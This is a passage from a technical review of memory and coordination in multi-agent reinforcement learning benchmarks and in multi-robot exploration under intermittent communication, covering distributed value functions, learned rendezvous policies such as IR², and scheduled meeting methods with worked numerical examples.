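O is the agent's current observation, A is its action, and M is its memory (the paper uses a different letter). H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the observation is known, and HAR is the amount by which memory reduces it. Suppose an agent turns left or right at a junction according to a sign it passed earlier, with both directions equally likely. The view at the junction leaves one bit of uncertainty about the turn, and memory removes it, so HAR is one bit. If the sign were at the junction, HAR would be zero.

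Private information flow (PIF) concerns two agents, i and j:

PIF(i→j) = I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ)

Here τ is an agent's past observations and actions. PIF measures how much knowing what agent i has seen and done helps predict agent j's next action when everything j has seen and done is already known. Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the uncertainty that remains without the added information, H(A | O) for HAR and H(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ) for PIF, so both range from 0 to 1.

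Estimates of such quantities from limited data can be above zero even when there is no real dependence. To correct for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each game, recalculated, and counted a value only if it exceeded the average for the shuffled data. They did the same for two other measures, one of whether teammates' simultaneous actions depend on each other and one of whether an agent's past helps predict a teammate's current action.

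The table gives the number of scenarios in each suite that met each criterion.

| Suite | Memory helped | Private information flow | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
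| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Only 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%) needed memory for high returns. MPE, which looks the simplest, was the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria. In one of its tasks, a speaker that cannot move sees the goal and must use a narrow message channel to guide a listener to it. In another, agents must spread out over different landmarks without any messages.

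The 43% figure depends heavily on which scenarios are in the audit. Overcooked supplies 16 of them, and none benefited from memory, but agents in the five V1 layouts see everything, so they had little to remember. Without those five, the share rises to exactly half. HAR did not affect the count because it exceeded the shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, which means agents' actions depended on the past even where this did not help them.

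A failed test can also mean that the algorithm made poor use of memory. In one MaBrax task, the recurrent agents scored about 1,000 points less than the memoryless ones, presumably because they were harder to train. Tessera and colleagues say that IPPO and MAPPO failed to exploit recurrent networks in Hanabi, and they warn that stronger or weaker algorithms could give different results for the same scenario. The measures describe the policies that these two algorithms found, so a better algorithm might still find a use for memory.

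A win for a recurrent network does not show that the agent learned what to remember or that it can update its memory. Memory helped on every SMAX V1 map, although blind agents had won on many of the SMAC maps that SMAX imitates. One possible reason is that a recurrent network can count steps, which is all it needs to play back a fixed list of moves. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026), agents solved the tested problems with untrained recurrent layers, while the other layers learned to read the traces of the past in them. According to *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing benchmarks mainly test whether an agent can keep information and rarely test whether it can replace outdated information.

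Under decentralised execution, the true value of PIF should always be zero, because agent j's action depends only on j's own history and random choices, and agent i's history adds nothing once j's is known. The positive values probably arise because the estimate captures j's history imperfectly, and i's history supplies some of what is missing. Shuffling does not correct for this, since it also breaks the link between j's actions and j's own history. PIF may still be a rough sign that teammates hold related information. It rose from 20% of layouts in Overcooked V1 to 82% in V2, which added hidden information about teammates. But it was equally common in SMAX V1 and V2, although SMACv2 was also meant to make hidden information matter more.

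### Conventions that fail with new partners

A year earlier, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) had shown how agents can coordinate without observing anything. In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Agents normally see the previous actions of two neighbours, but some were blind and received no observations, not even their own past actions.

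Trained together, the recurrent agents scored 9.97 and the blind recurrent agents 8.94. The agents had settled on conventions, fixed patterns of action that they all followed, so they did not need to watch each other. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four with scripted agents that do not adapt, the recurrent agents' score fell to 4.80 and the blind agents' to 4.57. Seeing their neighbours barely helped, because the agents had never learned to use what they saw.

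The same recurrent network learned to use memory or to ignore it depending on its partners in training. When new agents trained with two scripted partners from the start, the recurrent ones learned to predict those partners, while memoryless agents did worse and blind agents failed. The scripted partners repeated an action for several steps before moving to the next, and began each game at a random point in the cycle, so the agents could not rely on a convention agreed in advance.

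Robots from different makers could fail when they have to work together, like the corridor robots from separately trained pairs. Robots that work with people could fail in the same way.

### Opponents that change

Agents can also overfit to an opponent. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) trained MAPPO and QMIX agents in SMAX until they won nearly every battle against the default enemy, but the agents' performance collapsed when the enemy used a different strategy. Training against several strategies helped only partly. Those agents won about 60% of battles under conditions they had trained on and about 20% under new ones.

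The audited suites are all cooperative, and the enemies in SMAX follow scripts. Competitive games against strong opponents may demand more memory and closer observation, because a good opponent will learn to exploit any fixed sequence of moves, whereas partners follow a convention that helps them too. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) reports that memory was critically important in running-with-scissors, a competitive game in which each observation reveals little about the opponent. Straka and colleagues' agent for Generals.io also receives a memory of earlier observations along with the current one.

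A competitive game does not always require a network with memory. The *Simplex Neural Population Learning* agents played goofspiel, a two-player card game, with a memoryless network because each observation included the whole history of the game. A comparison of recurrent and memoryless agents therefore depends partly on what the observations include. In Pommerman, a bomb still explodes on schedule after an agent loses sight of it, so remembering the bomb should help unless the observation already includes it.

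## Two robots mapping a building when the radio fails

Agents can win some StarCraft battles by replaying a memorised list of moves, but a robot in an unmapped building has to choose each destination based on what it has found so far and, if it has a teammate, where that teammate is probably going. *Coordinated Multi-Robot Exploration Under Communication Constraints Using Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Matignon, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2012) describes a method for doing this when the robots' radio link is intermittent. Meisheri and colleagues cited this paper on exploration when they connected Pommerman to real problems.

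### Frontiers and who goes where

An exploring robot usually stores its map as a grid of small squares, each with a probability of being occupied. Squares that no sensor beam has reached are unknown. A frontier is the border between free and unknown squares, and a robot that drives to one will probably see new parts of the building.

With several robots, the difficulty is that they may all choose the same frontier. In 2005 Burgard, Moors and colleagues, in *Coordinated Multi-Robot Exploration*, dealt with this by assigning targets one at a time:

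1. Find the cheapest route from each robot to each frontier square. Moving onto a square costs the distance multiplied by the probability that something occupies the square.
2. Give every frontier square a utility of 1.
3. Find the robot and the square with the highest value of U − βV, where U is the square's utility, V is the cost of the route and β sets how much cost matters. Send that robot to that square.
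4. Lower the utility of the frontier squares that the robot will probably see from its target. A square at distance d loses 1 − d/r, where r is the range of the sensor. Squares out of range or behind an obstacle lose nothing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every robot has a target.

If the sensor reaches 5 m, a frontier square 2 m from the chosen target drops in value from 1 to 0.4 for the next robot, and the target itself drops to 0. Exploration took about the same time for any β between 0.01 and 50.

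Burgard and colleagues showed the effect with two real robots in a 14 × 8 m area with two rooms off a corridor. When each robot went to the nearest frontier, both drove down the corridor. The faster one explored the far room, then entered the other room before its partner could get back there. The partner contributed nothing, and the job took 49 seconds. With the assignment method, the robots took one room each and finished in 35 seconds. This was a single demonstration, but the method also clearly beat the nearest-frontier rule in simulations with 45 runs for each team size and building.

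Step 3 is greedy, so it can miss a better overall assignment. Checking every assignment is impractical for large teams, because ten robots can be assigned to twenty frontier squares in about 670 billion ways. Robots that used a randomised search for better assignments explored only slightly faster, and the difference was not significant.

The procedure makes one calculation for all the robots, so they have to be in contact. When some are out of range, Burgard and colleagues apply it separately to each group that can still communicate. Robots repeated more of each other's work if they forgot their teammates' targets as soon as contact broke, so each robot remembers the last targets it knew of. In simulation, a radio range of about 30% of the building's diameter worked as well as unlimited range. Restricted communication may therefore slow exploration only a little, as long as the robots come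 back into range now and then.

Other researchers have let robots bid for targets. Matignon and colleagues wanted each robot to choose its own target without central calculation or negotiation.

### The distributed value function

Matignon and colleagues modelled exploration as a Dec-MDP, which is a Dec-POMDP whose agents could work out the full state if they pooled their observations. Solving such a problem exactly is intractable for the reasons Bernstein and colleagues gave, so Matignon and colleagues gave each robot its own single-agent problem, corrected for what the other robots will probably do. The time needed to solve a single-agent problem grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the separate solutions are not guaranteed to form the best plan for the team.

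The correction comes from distributed value functions, a technique that Schneider and colleagues introduced in 1999 for reinforcement learning with several agents. Robot i calculates

Vᵢ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) ( Vᵢ(s′) − Σⱼ fᵢⱼ P(s′ | sⱼ) Vⱼ(s′) ) ]

- Vᵢ(s) is the value to robot i of being in state s, here a place on the map. It counts the rewards the robot can expect from there on, reduced wherever teammates are likely to go.
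- R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in s. Places near a frontier carry rewards.
- γ is the discount, which makes distant rewards worth less.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the robot from s to s′.
- sⱼ is the position of teammate j, and P(s′ | sⱼ) is the probability that j will go from there to s′.
- Vⱼ(s′) is the value of s′ to teammate j.
- fᵢⱼ is a weight that sets how strongly j's interests count against i's.

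Without the last sum, this is the Bellman equation, which describes the best behaviour for a robot on its own. The last sum, taken over all teammates, lowers the value of a place that a teammate is likely to reach and that is valuable to that teammate.

Because the robots are identical, robot i calculates Vⱼ itself instead of receiving it from robot j. It solves the ordinary Bellman equation on its own map and uses the result for every teammate. This calculation has no correction for other robots, so each robot predicts that its teammates will ignore everyone else, although they are adjusting to it in the same way.

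The weight fᵢⱼ is the largest reward on the map divided by the largest value of Vⱼ. A value adds up rewards over many steps, so it can be much larger than any single reward. The weight scales it down so that each subtraction for a teammate takes at most the largest reward off a place.

Matignon, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2015) explain in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Planning to Explore and Perceive* that the robots never collect the rewards. As a robot approaches a frontier, its laser reveals what lies beyond, so the frontier retreats and the reward moves with it. Plans therefore go out of date quickly, and each robot makes a new one about once a second.

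### One decision, worked through

Suppose robots A and B can each go to one of two goals, each worth 10, and the discount is 0.9 per step. A is 2 steps from the left goal and 3 from the right. B is 1 step from the left goal and 4 from the right. A goal d steps away is worth 10 × 0.9ᵈ, so A values the left goal at 8.10 and the right at 7.29, while B values them at 9.00 and 6.56. Both go left, and A's trip is wasted because B gets there first.

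Each robot now lowers the value of a goal by the chance that the other will take it. A thinks B will go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. B is less sure about A and gives each direction a probability of 0.5. For brevity, this example leaves out what the full equation would subtract for places along the way.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Left goal, uncorrected | 8.10 | 9.00 |
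| Right goal, uncorrected | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| Left goal, corrected | 8.10 × 0.2 = 1.62 | 9.00 × 0.5 = 4.50 |
| Right goal, corrected | 7.29 × 0.8 = 5.83 | 6.56 × 0.5 = 3.28 |

Robot A goes right and robot B goes left, which is the better of the two ways to split up. Neither has told the other its plan.

Whether the robots split up depends on their estimates. If B put the chance that A goes left at 0.6, the left goal would be worth 3.60 to B and the right goal 3.94, so B would go right, as would A. They would probably resolve this conflict after a second or two, when A's movement gave B a better idea of where A was heading, but only if B knew where A was.

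### Guessing where the teammate went

When the radio works, the robots exchange their positions and laser scans, so each has the other's discoveries on its map. When it fails, they exchange nothing, and each robot has only its teammate's last known position sⱼ and the time Δtⱼ since it received that position.

In principle, the robot could still calculate where its teammate is likely to go. It would list every path the teammate could have taken from sⱼ in the time Δtⱼ, work out the probability of each, and add up the probabilities of the paths that lead to a given place. There are far too many paths to do this every second.

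Matignon and colleagues therefore spread the probability outwards over the map from the last known position, like a wave that has to go around walls. They write that the resulting numbers "can be consistent with probabilities", which is a weaker claim than saying they are the correct probabilities. The robot uses the same procedure when the radio works, but starts from an up-to-date position.

The equation for radio breaks includes the elapsed time Δtⱼ, but the published algorithm lists only the last known position as an input to the wave. As published, it therefore produces the same guess for a teammate that lost contact two seconds ago as for one that lost contact a minute ago, unless the map has changed. Matignon and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well during long breaks.

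Relying on an old position can send both robots to the same goal. Suppose the radio failed while B was near the right goal, and B has since driven over to the left. From the old position, A might estimate only a 0.2 chance that B goes left. The left goal is then worth 8.10 × 0.8 = 6.48 to A and the right goal 7.29 × 0.2 = 1.46, so A follows B to the left. A would also have gone left if it had ignored B altogether, so the guess did not make the outcome worse in this case.

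The value function makes close encounters rarer but doesn't prevent them all. When two robots in radio contact come too close to each other, they follow a separate set of rules. If they are face to face or one is following the other, one stops until the other has passed, and if they are closer still, one backs up. During a radio break these rules don't work, and the robots rely only on their collision sensors.

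### Second place behind a single robot

Matignon and colleagues built the system for CAROTTE, a contest that the French defence procurement agency and the French national research agency ran over three years. Five teams entered robots that had to explore an arena of about 120 m² without human help, map it, find and identify objects such as chairs and fans, and return to the start before time ran out. The arena typically had ten or more rooms, with floors of carpet, grating or sand.

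The team came second with two six-wheeled robots. This must have been in 2011, because Matignon and colleagues first used distributed value functions in the contest's second year and announced the result before the third contest in June 2012.

CoreBots won that year, as it had in the first edition. *CoreBot M* (Steux, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2011) describes its entry, a single robot with a hand-written strategy. The robot picked a spot by weighing how much it could observe there against the distance, drove there and turned around to look. According to AFIA (2016), the French association for artificial intelligence, it could explore and map about ten rooms and return to the start in under five minutes. A single robot doesn't have to coordinate with a teammate or depend on a radio link that can fail. In an arena this small, a second robot may not have been worth the trouble, although a team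 with five small robots won the last edition in 2012.

A contest ranking is also a poor test of a planning method. CAROTTE judged the maps and object detection as well as the exploration, so a team's ranking could depend on factors other than how its robots chose their targets. Matignon and colleagues later said that their object recognition had been poor in the first two years. The camera took pictures at a fixed rate along the robot's exploration route, so it missed some objects and photographed empty areas several times. The team later added a reward for photographing explored areas. In simulation, robots with this reward found all the objects but took longer than robots that only explored.

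Second place does not show that the robots coped with radio breaks either. In *Distributed Value Functions for the Coordination of Decentralized Decision Makers*, Matignon, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2012) report the same ranking for a version of the method that assumes permanent communication, and they list radio breaks as future work.

The real-robot experiments in the paper that Meisheri and colleagues cited do not fill this gap, because the radio link never broke during those runs. The two robots divided up the space, and in one case a robot waited while the other went through a door. Matignon and colleagues mention that exploration remained efficient despite temporary network errors in other tests, but they give no measurements.

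### Simulated radio breaks

The evidence about radio breaks therefore comes from simulation. Matignon and colleagues ran the same decision software in two simulated office buildings, the first with four robots and the second with three. The radio failed at five random moments in each run, for 25 seconds each time in the first building and 40 seconds in the second. They measured how long the team took to explore the building and return to the start, and how much time robots spent within a metre of each other.

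They compared four conditions:

- The robots never communicated, and each planned as if it were alone.
- The radio always worked, and the robots used distributed value functions.
- The radio failed five times, and during each break the robots planned as if they were alone.
- The radio failed five times, and during each break the robots went on using distributed value functions, with the wave spreading from each teammate's last known position.

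Robots in constant contact were fastest, and those that never communicated were slowest because each had to explore the whole building. The full method was only slightly slower than constant contact, and its robots spent far less time close together than those that planned alone during breaks in contact. The difference was smaller in the second building, where the layout often kept the robots apart anyway.

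These results make it plausible that guessing where a teammate is works better than ignoring the teammate. They are weak evidence of how much better, because Matignon and colleagues averaged only five runs per condition and report no statistical test. The researchers also chose crowded buildings because robots meet often there, which makes a difference in close encounters easier to see. The method might make little difference in a more open building.

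The comparison with robots that plan alone during breaks in communication has another weakness. Matignon and colleagues attribute this behaviour to Burgard and colleagues, but Burgard's robots remembered their teammates' last targets because forgetting them led to repeated work. The simulated competitor was therefore weaker than the published method. A fairer test would have compared guessing from a teammate's last known position with remembering its last known target. Remembering the target might even work better, since the robot would know where its teammate intended to go and not only where it was.

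The breaks were also unlike many real ones because they began at random, wherever the robots were, whereas a radio is more likely to fail when robots are far apart. Matignon and colleagues chose random failures because earlier work had dealt only with limited range. But robots that are far apart are the least likely to get in each other's way, so a test with range limits might have shown a smaller benefit.

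### How the case answers the five questions

Neither robot knows what lies beyond the frontier, and during a radio break neither knows where the other is or what it has found. This hidden information affects their decisions. In the worked example, A's choice depends entirely on where it thinks B is going.

But the model leaves out much of what a real robot cannot observe, because it assumes that each robot knows its position on the map. A Pommerman agent gets its exact position from the game, whereas a real robot needs separate mapping software to work it out by matching laser scans. This was difficult in CAROTTE, where Steux and colleagues had their robot lock the map of each room as it left so that a mirror in the next room could not corrupt it.

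The robots need little memory beyond the map, which contains everything they have seen. They only have to add each teammate's last known position, much as a Pommerman agent has to remember a bomb that has gone out of sight.

Each robot also runs its own planner on its own computer and takes no orders, even when the radio works. The task did not require this, since another CAROTTE team had three humanoid robots report to a central server, which told them where to explore. The independence has limits, because each robot predicts the others by assuming that they are copies of itself. Matignon and colleagues say that robots of different types would need one value function per type. The robots could fail to predict a teammate with different software, much as the agents in the previous section coordinated only with partners from their own training.

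Communication is restricted, but much less than in Pommerman. Matignon's robots send each other whole laser scans most of the time, and their problem is coping when the link occasionally drops.

The robots share one goal, and the equation has no term for an opponent. The only competition was between the teams that entered CAROTTE, and it did not affect how a robot chose its next frontier.

The robots use nothing learned on a game. The paper is older than Pommerman, and its robots plan instead of learning, calculating the best action from a model they already have. Non-stationarity and credit assignment, which cause so much trouble in multi-agent learning, therefore do not arise. Sparse and delayed reward, the third feature on Meisheri and colleagues' list, is not a problem either, because the planner places the rewards on the map itself and can calculate their value from any distance. The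 idea of distributed value functions did move from reinforcement learning to planning, but Matignon and colleagues do not trace it to a game.

The closest parallel with Pommerman is its pessimistic search programs, which treated other agents as if they could be on any square within their reach. Matignon's robots similarly spread the possible positions of a teammate they had lost contact with over the map. The programs did this to avoid being trapped, while the robots did it to avoid exploring the same room as a teammate. The robots did it first, so they cannot have taken the technique from Pommerman. Later researchers have replaced the planner with learned policies, which are a better place to look for methods that came from games.

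## Exploration policies that learn when to meet

When the radio failed, Matignon's robots could only estimate where their teammates had gone until it worked again. In a large building, robots also lose contact by spreading out. A robot out of contact can keep exploring, but it may map rooms that a teammate has already mapped. Turning back to share its map avoids this, but the robot spends the trip in corridors it has already mapped. Researchers call a meeting to exchange maps a rendezvous, and much recent work on exploration studies when one is worth the trip.

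The benefit of communication between robots depends on the environment. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration with Probabilistic Peer Intent and Multi-hop Plan Propagation*, Jamwal, Chebrolu and Kalyanakrishnan (2026) simulated five robots using the same planner under two conditions. In one, the robots could exchange plans only within 15 m and in line of sight. In the other, each robot always knew the others' plans, which cut the time to cover 95% of the map by 31% in a forest, 29% in open space and 21% in a tunnel network, but by only 7% in an urban map.

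The simplest strategy is to leave meetings to chance. Robots can also stay in communication range all the time, which keeps them bunched together. Or they can agree on a time and place before they separate, but they have to choose the place before they know the building, and it may turn out to be a long way back. In a pursuit strategy, a robot goes after a teammate when the expected gain seems to justify the detour, using the teammate's last known position, which may be badly out of date.

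### How IR² chooses where to go

In *IR²*, Tan, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to decide when robots should meet. Each robot runs its own copy of the network on its own observations. Tan and colleagues call the problem a Dec-POMDP, but each robot maximises its own return, so strictly it is a partially observable stochastic game.

The robot plans on a graph instead of the full map. The nodes are places where it could stand, and the edges join nearby places with a clear line between them. The graph is dense around the robot, but farther away it includes only the paths that lead to a frontier or a teammate. Robots in radio contact merge their graphs and delete nodes that are unnecessary for keeping the graph connected.

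Each node carries five pieces of information:

- its coordinates
- the number of frontier points visible from it
- whether the robot has already been there
- whether the robot itself, a teammate or nobody is standing there, which the robot updates only when it is in contact
- its map surplus, s

The map surplus is what draws robots together. Suppose a robot thinks it has mapped ΔM more area than a teammate who is a distance D away. A node at distance d along the path to that teammate gets

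s = s_min + (ΔM − s_min) × d/D

where s_min is a small constant. If ΔM is 400, s_min is 40 and the teammate is 60 m away, a node halfway there gets 220 and the teammate's own node gets 400. The values form a trail that rises towards the teammate. If ΔM is below a threshold, there is no trail.

The surplus measures only what the robot could share with its teammate, because the robot cannot know what the teammate has found since they parted. A robot that has found little therefore gets no trail to follow, even if its teammate has mapped half the building.

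The network uses attention to calculate a similarity score for each pair of nodes, turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and replace each node's description with a weighted average of all the descriptions. After several rounds, the description of a nearby node also reflects frontiers and teammates at the far end of the map. The network then compares the robot's current node with its neighbours and gives each neighbour a probability. After training, the robot always moves to the most probable one. The robot has no separate command for meeting, so a rendezvous happens when a series of ordinary moves ends near a teammate.

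During training, the reward for each move was

r = α₁rₒ + α₂r_d + α₃r_f + α₄r_s + r_c

- rₒ is the number of frontier points visible from the new position.
- r_d is a penalty for the distance travelled.
- r_f counts the frontier points that the move adds to the combined map of the whole team.
- r_s is the map surplus at the new position, which pays the robot for following a trail.
- r_c is a bonus for finishing.

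The weights α set how much each part counts. During training, the simulator computes r_f from the combined map, which no robot sees, so that a robot earns nothing from this term for exploring an area a teammate has already explored. This is centralised training with decentralised execution, with the shared information in the reward.

Tan and colleagues trained the network in two stages with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The first stage used 10,000 maps, half of them simple and half made of long corridors that keep robots out of contact. The second used 6,000 harder maps of up to 250 × 250 m. After the second stage, the robots finished 87% of the hardest test maps in time, up from 35%. On the corridor maps, they finished 94% in time, down from 97%, and needed 21% more steps. Tan and colleagues suspect that the robots had learned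 to wait for each other at junctions, which is of little use in a corridor. If so, the waiting is a convention that might fail with a partner from a different training run.

A second network, trained without the map surplus, finished 84% of the hardest maps, almost as many, but its robots travelled 29% farther.

### Comparison with planned meetings and pursuit

Tan and colleagues tested IR² in Gazebo, a simulator with realistic vehicles and sensors, on three maps not used in training. They compared it with a method that plans each rendezvous in advance and with a pursuit planner by Cao and colleagues. Robots could communicate within 30 m of each other. The table shows the volume that IR² and the pursuit planner mapped per metre travelled and per second, where higher is better.

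| Map | Robots | Pursuit, m³ per metre | IR², m³ per metre | Pursuit, m³ per second | IR², m³ per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 2 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| Indoor | 3 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| Indoor | 4 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 16.4 |
| Forest | 2 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 88.1 | 78.0 |
| Forest | 4 | 58.2 | 77.1 | 103.0 | 131.1 |
| Forest | 6 | 70.9 | 79.4 | 110.3 | 132.6 |
| Campus | 2 | 31.0 | 26.8 | 57.7 | 46.7 |
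| Campus | 4 | 31.6 | 35.2 | 59.7 | 57.3 |
| Campus | 6 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 63.5 | 58.4 |

IR² mapped more per metre travelled in seven of the nine settings, by 6.6% to 34.1%. The abstract describes this as 6.6–34.1% shorter paths, but mapping 34.1% more per metre shortens the path for the same map by only about 25%. IR² mapped more per second in only four settings, and a rescue team would care about time. It mapped at least 27% more per metre than the method with planned meetings. That method's time scores mean little because it ran in slow MATLAB code.

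Each figure is an average of three runs, and the spread is wide. For four robots in the forest, IR² averaged 77.1 with a standard deviation of 27.6. Pursuit often stopped before it had mapped 99% of the area, and Tan and colleagues counted only its runs that reached 99%, which makes it look better than it is.

Both settings in which IR² mapped less per metre had two robots in partly open terrain. Tan and colleagues think their robots learned from the maze-like training maps to separate early and meet late. In open terrain a teammate can go in many directions, so its last known position is little help after a long separation.

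They also replaced the fixed 30 m range with a model of signal strength. In such models, the received power is the transmitted power minus a path loss:

PL(d) = PL(d₀) + 10n log₁₀(d/d₀)

Here d is the distance, d₀ is a reference distance and n depends on the surroundings. In open air n is 2, so doubling the distance reduces the received power by 6 decibels, to a quarter. The IR² experiments used a version that also accounts for obstacles. Two robots can communicate if the received power reaches a threshold. With this model, IR² mapped up to 30% less per metre indoors, because the walls blocked the signal, and up to 57% more in the forest. The radio model could therefore matter more than the choice between IR² and pursuit.

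### Learning with other limits

IR² assumes a laser scanner that covers all directions. A small drone with a camera has to decide which way to face as well as where to go, which multiplies its options. *MARVEL* (2025) presents a learned policy for such robots that first discards the options likely to reveal little. In the paper's tests, it beat existing planners and worked with different team sizes, sensor ranges and fields of view, though only in two dimensions. Unlike IR², it mainly addresses where to look rather than when to meet.

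Robots that do meet may pass on mistakes. In *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Exploration*, Rajasekar and Ratnoo (2026) use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and reconstruct it, to turn a map of 512 × 512 cells into 2,048 numbers that robots send each other. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because each cell needs only one bit. If each number takes 32 bits, the message is still a quarter of the size of the raw map.

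The receiving robot then weighs its own map against the others. If n neighbours have explored a cell that the robot has also explored, its own view gets the weight

W = (n − 1)β + 1

and each neighbour's view gets the weight 1. Rajasekar and Ratnoo call β the trust parameter, although a higher β means less trust in others. They trained with β = 0.8. Suppose a robot thinks a cell is free and has three such neighbours. Its own view then has a weight of 2.6. If all three report an obstacle, they hold 3 of the 5.6 votes and the robot changes its map. If only two do, it keeps its own view. When the researchers added noise to the messages, higher values of β gave more accurate maps. Robots also send only what they have seen themselves, so an error cannot travel from robot to robot.

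Ten robots explored 80% of a map in 162 to 250 seconds on average, depending on the density of obstacles, while a single robot always ran out of time at 900 seconds. Rajasekar and Ratnoo did not compare their system with any other method, so these times do not show whether learning helped.

In *Investigating the Impact of Communication-Induced Action Space on Exploration of Unknown Environments*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2024) had each robot choose at every step whether to move in one of eight directions, stay put or communicate, so sharing a map used up a turn. Without a reward for communicating, four robots successfully explored 60 of 100 test arenas. With a reward that grew with what a robot had discovered since its last contact, they explored 86. But a third group, trained with a different communication reward, explored 79 without sharing any map data, so much of the improvement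 must have come from something other than exchanging maps.

### Deciding without learning

Ribeiro da Silva, Chaimowicz and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration with Intermittent Rendezvous*, schedule meetings the way a factory schedules jobs. The robots are the machines, and each job is a stretch of exploration that ends when part of the team meets. For example, robots 1 and 2 might meet after 50 steps while robot 3 keeps exploring. On ten city maps, four simulated robots needed 27% to 42% fewer steps than the best of three alternatives. But the robots in all three alternatives had more to do, because they also had to deliver their data to a base station or a chain of relays.

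A fixed appointment can become a bad idea by the time it is due. Rossano, Lim and How (2026), in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows*, deal with this in MACE, a planning method that lets a robot skip a meeting:

1. When two robots are in contact, they merge their maps, divide up the unexplored regions and set a time for the next meeting.
2. They estimate where each will be exploring and look for two spots in sight of each other that make the longer of their two trips as short as possible. The meeting points lie on the line between these spots.
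3. As the time approaches, each robot looks for a route that passes the most valuable frontiers and still reaches a meeting point in time.
4. If there is such a route, the robot goes to the first frontier on it and then plans again. If there is none, it carries on exploring until the next scheduled time.

Suppose a robot has 200 seconds left to reach the meeting point, which is 150 seconds away. It can visit a frontier that adds 40 seconds to the trip, but not one that adds 80. If it were 260 seconds away, it would skip the meeting. Each robot decides alone, so one can arrive and find nobody there. It then waits for a while and leaves. After many missed meetings, attendance becomes compulsory.

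Rossano and colleagues tested three simulated robots from 20 starting positions on each of four maps. MACE cut exploration time by up to 23% compared with existing strategies. Its average gain over robots that met only by chance was much smaller, at 3.1% in a small maze, 1.9% in a tunnel network, 8.9% in an urban neighbourhood and 10.3% in the tunnel network with extra connections. Planning helped more in the worst quarter of trials, where robots that met only by chance repeated more of each other's work.

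The maps help explain the differences. Rossano and colleagues calculated the probability that two random places on a map are in contact, and how much traffic must pass through a few corridors. In a small maze, or in tunnels with bottlenecks, robots run into each other anyway. All three strategies chose frontiers in the same way, so the comparison isolates the value of the meetings well. But the simulation was a simple grid in which every robot knew its exact position, and the researchers adjusted the settings to each map.

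In a rescue, somebody outside the building also needs the map. *PRoID* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compares two rates to decide when a robot should return to base. The current rate is the unreported area divided by the time needed to get back. The predicted rate adds the area the robot is predicted to see on the way to the next frontier, and divides the total by the time to go there and then return. A neural network trained on floor plans predicts the unseen rooms. The robot returns if the current rate exceeds α times the predicted rate.

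Suppose a robot has 300 m² to report and is 60 seconds from base, a rate of 5 m² per second. Visiting the next frontier before returning is expected to add 180 m² but would take 120 seconds in all, so the robot would report 480 m² at a rate of 4 m² per second. With α = 1 the robot returns now, and with α = 2 it continues to the frontier. In tests with three robots, coverage rose from 49.0% of the building at α = 1 to 67.9% at α = 2. That was the highest value tried, so a higher one might work better.

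When no robot broke down, this rule was hardly better than exploring until the last moment and then returning. Three robots delivered data on 68.4% of the building with the rule and 67.1% without it. The difference was far larger when robots could break down and lose their data. With two robots, a version of the rule that multiplies each rate by the probability of surviving the trip delivered 42.8%, compared with 18.8% for a single return at the end.

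### Learned and planned methods on the same maps

At least two studies besides IR² make this comparison, and the results depend on who ran the test. Tan, Pizarro Bejarano and Nejat (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration with Macro Actions*, compared their learned policy, MADE-Net, with Matignon's planner on ten random 20 × 20 grids. With working communication, three robots running MADE-Net finished in 45 steps on average and travelled 154 m in total, compared with 65 steps and 271 m for the planner. MADE-Net also did better at every level of radio failure. Its computing time for 40 trials was 44 seconds, compared with 2,040 seconds for the planner, although training MADE-Net had taken more than 350 hours.

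It helped MADE-Net that the grids resembled those it had trained on. The radio failures were also milder than Matignon's, because a robot could still see teammates within its sensing range. A comparison within the study is more useful, as the same network needed 53 steps when it trained without the team's shared information, 8 more than with it. This is direct evidence that centralised training helped, which Sun and colleagues' Pommerman experiments could not provide.

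Jamwal and colleagues, whose own method is a planner, found the opposite. In the forest, five robots running *MARVEL* took 155 seconds to cover 95% of the map, while an existing planner called DMCE took 117. In open space, MARVEL took 289 seconds and DMCE took 151. On the urban and tunnel maps, not every MARVEL run reached even 90% within the 450-second limit. However, MARVEL's robots repeated the least work. In the forest, 20% of the explored area was mapped by more than one robot, compared with 50% for DMCE. Jamwal and colleagues do not say whether they retrained MARVEL for their maps and sensors, and a policy built for a narrow field of view may perform worse without retraining.

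No study covered here tests IR² or any other learned method against MACE. Rossano and colleagues list a comparison with a pursuit planner as future work.

### Real robots and methods from games

| System | How it decides | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
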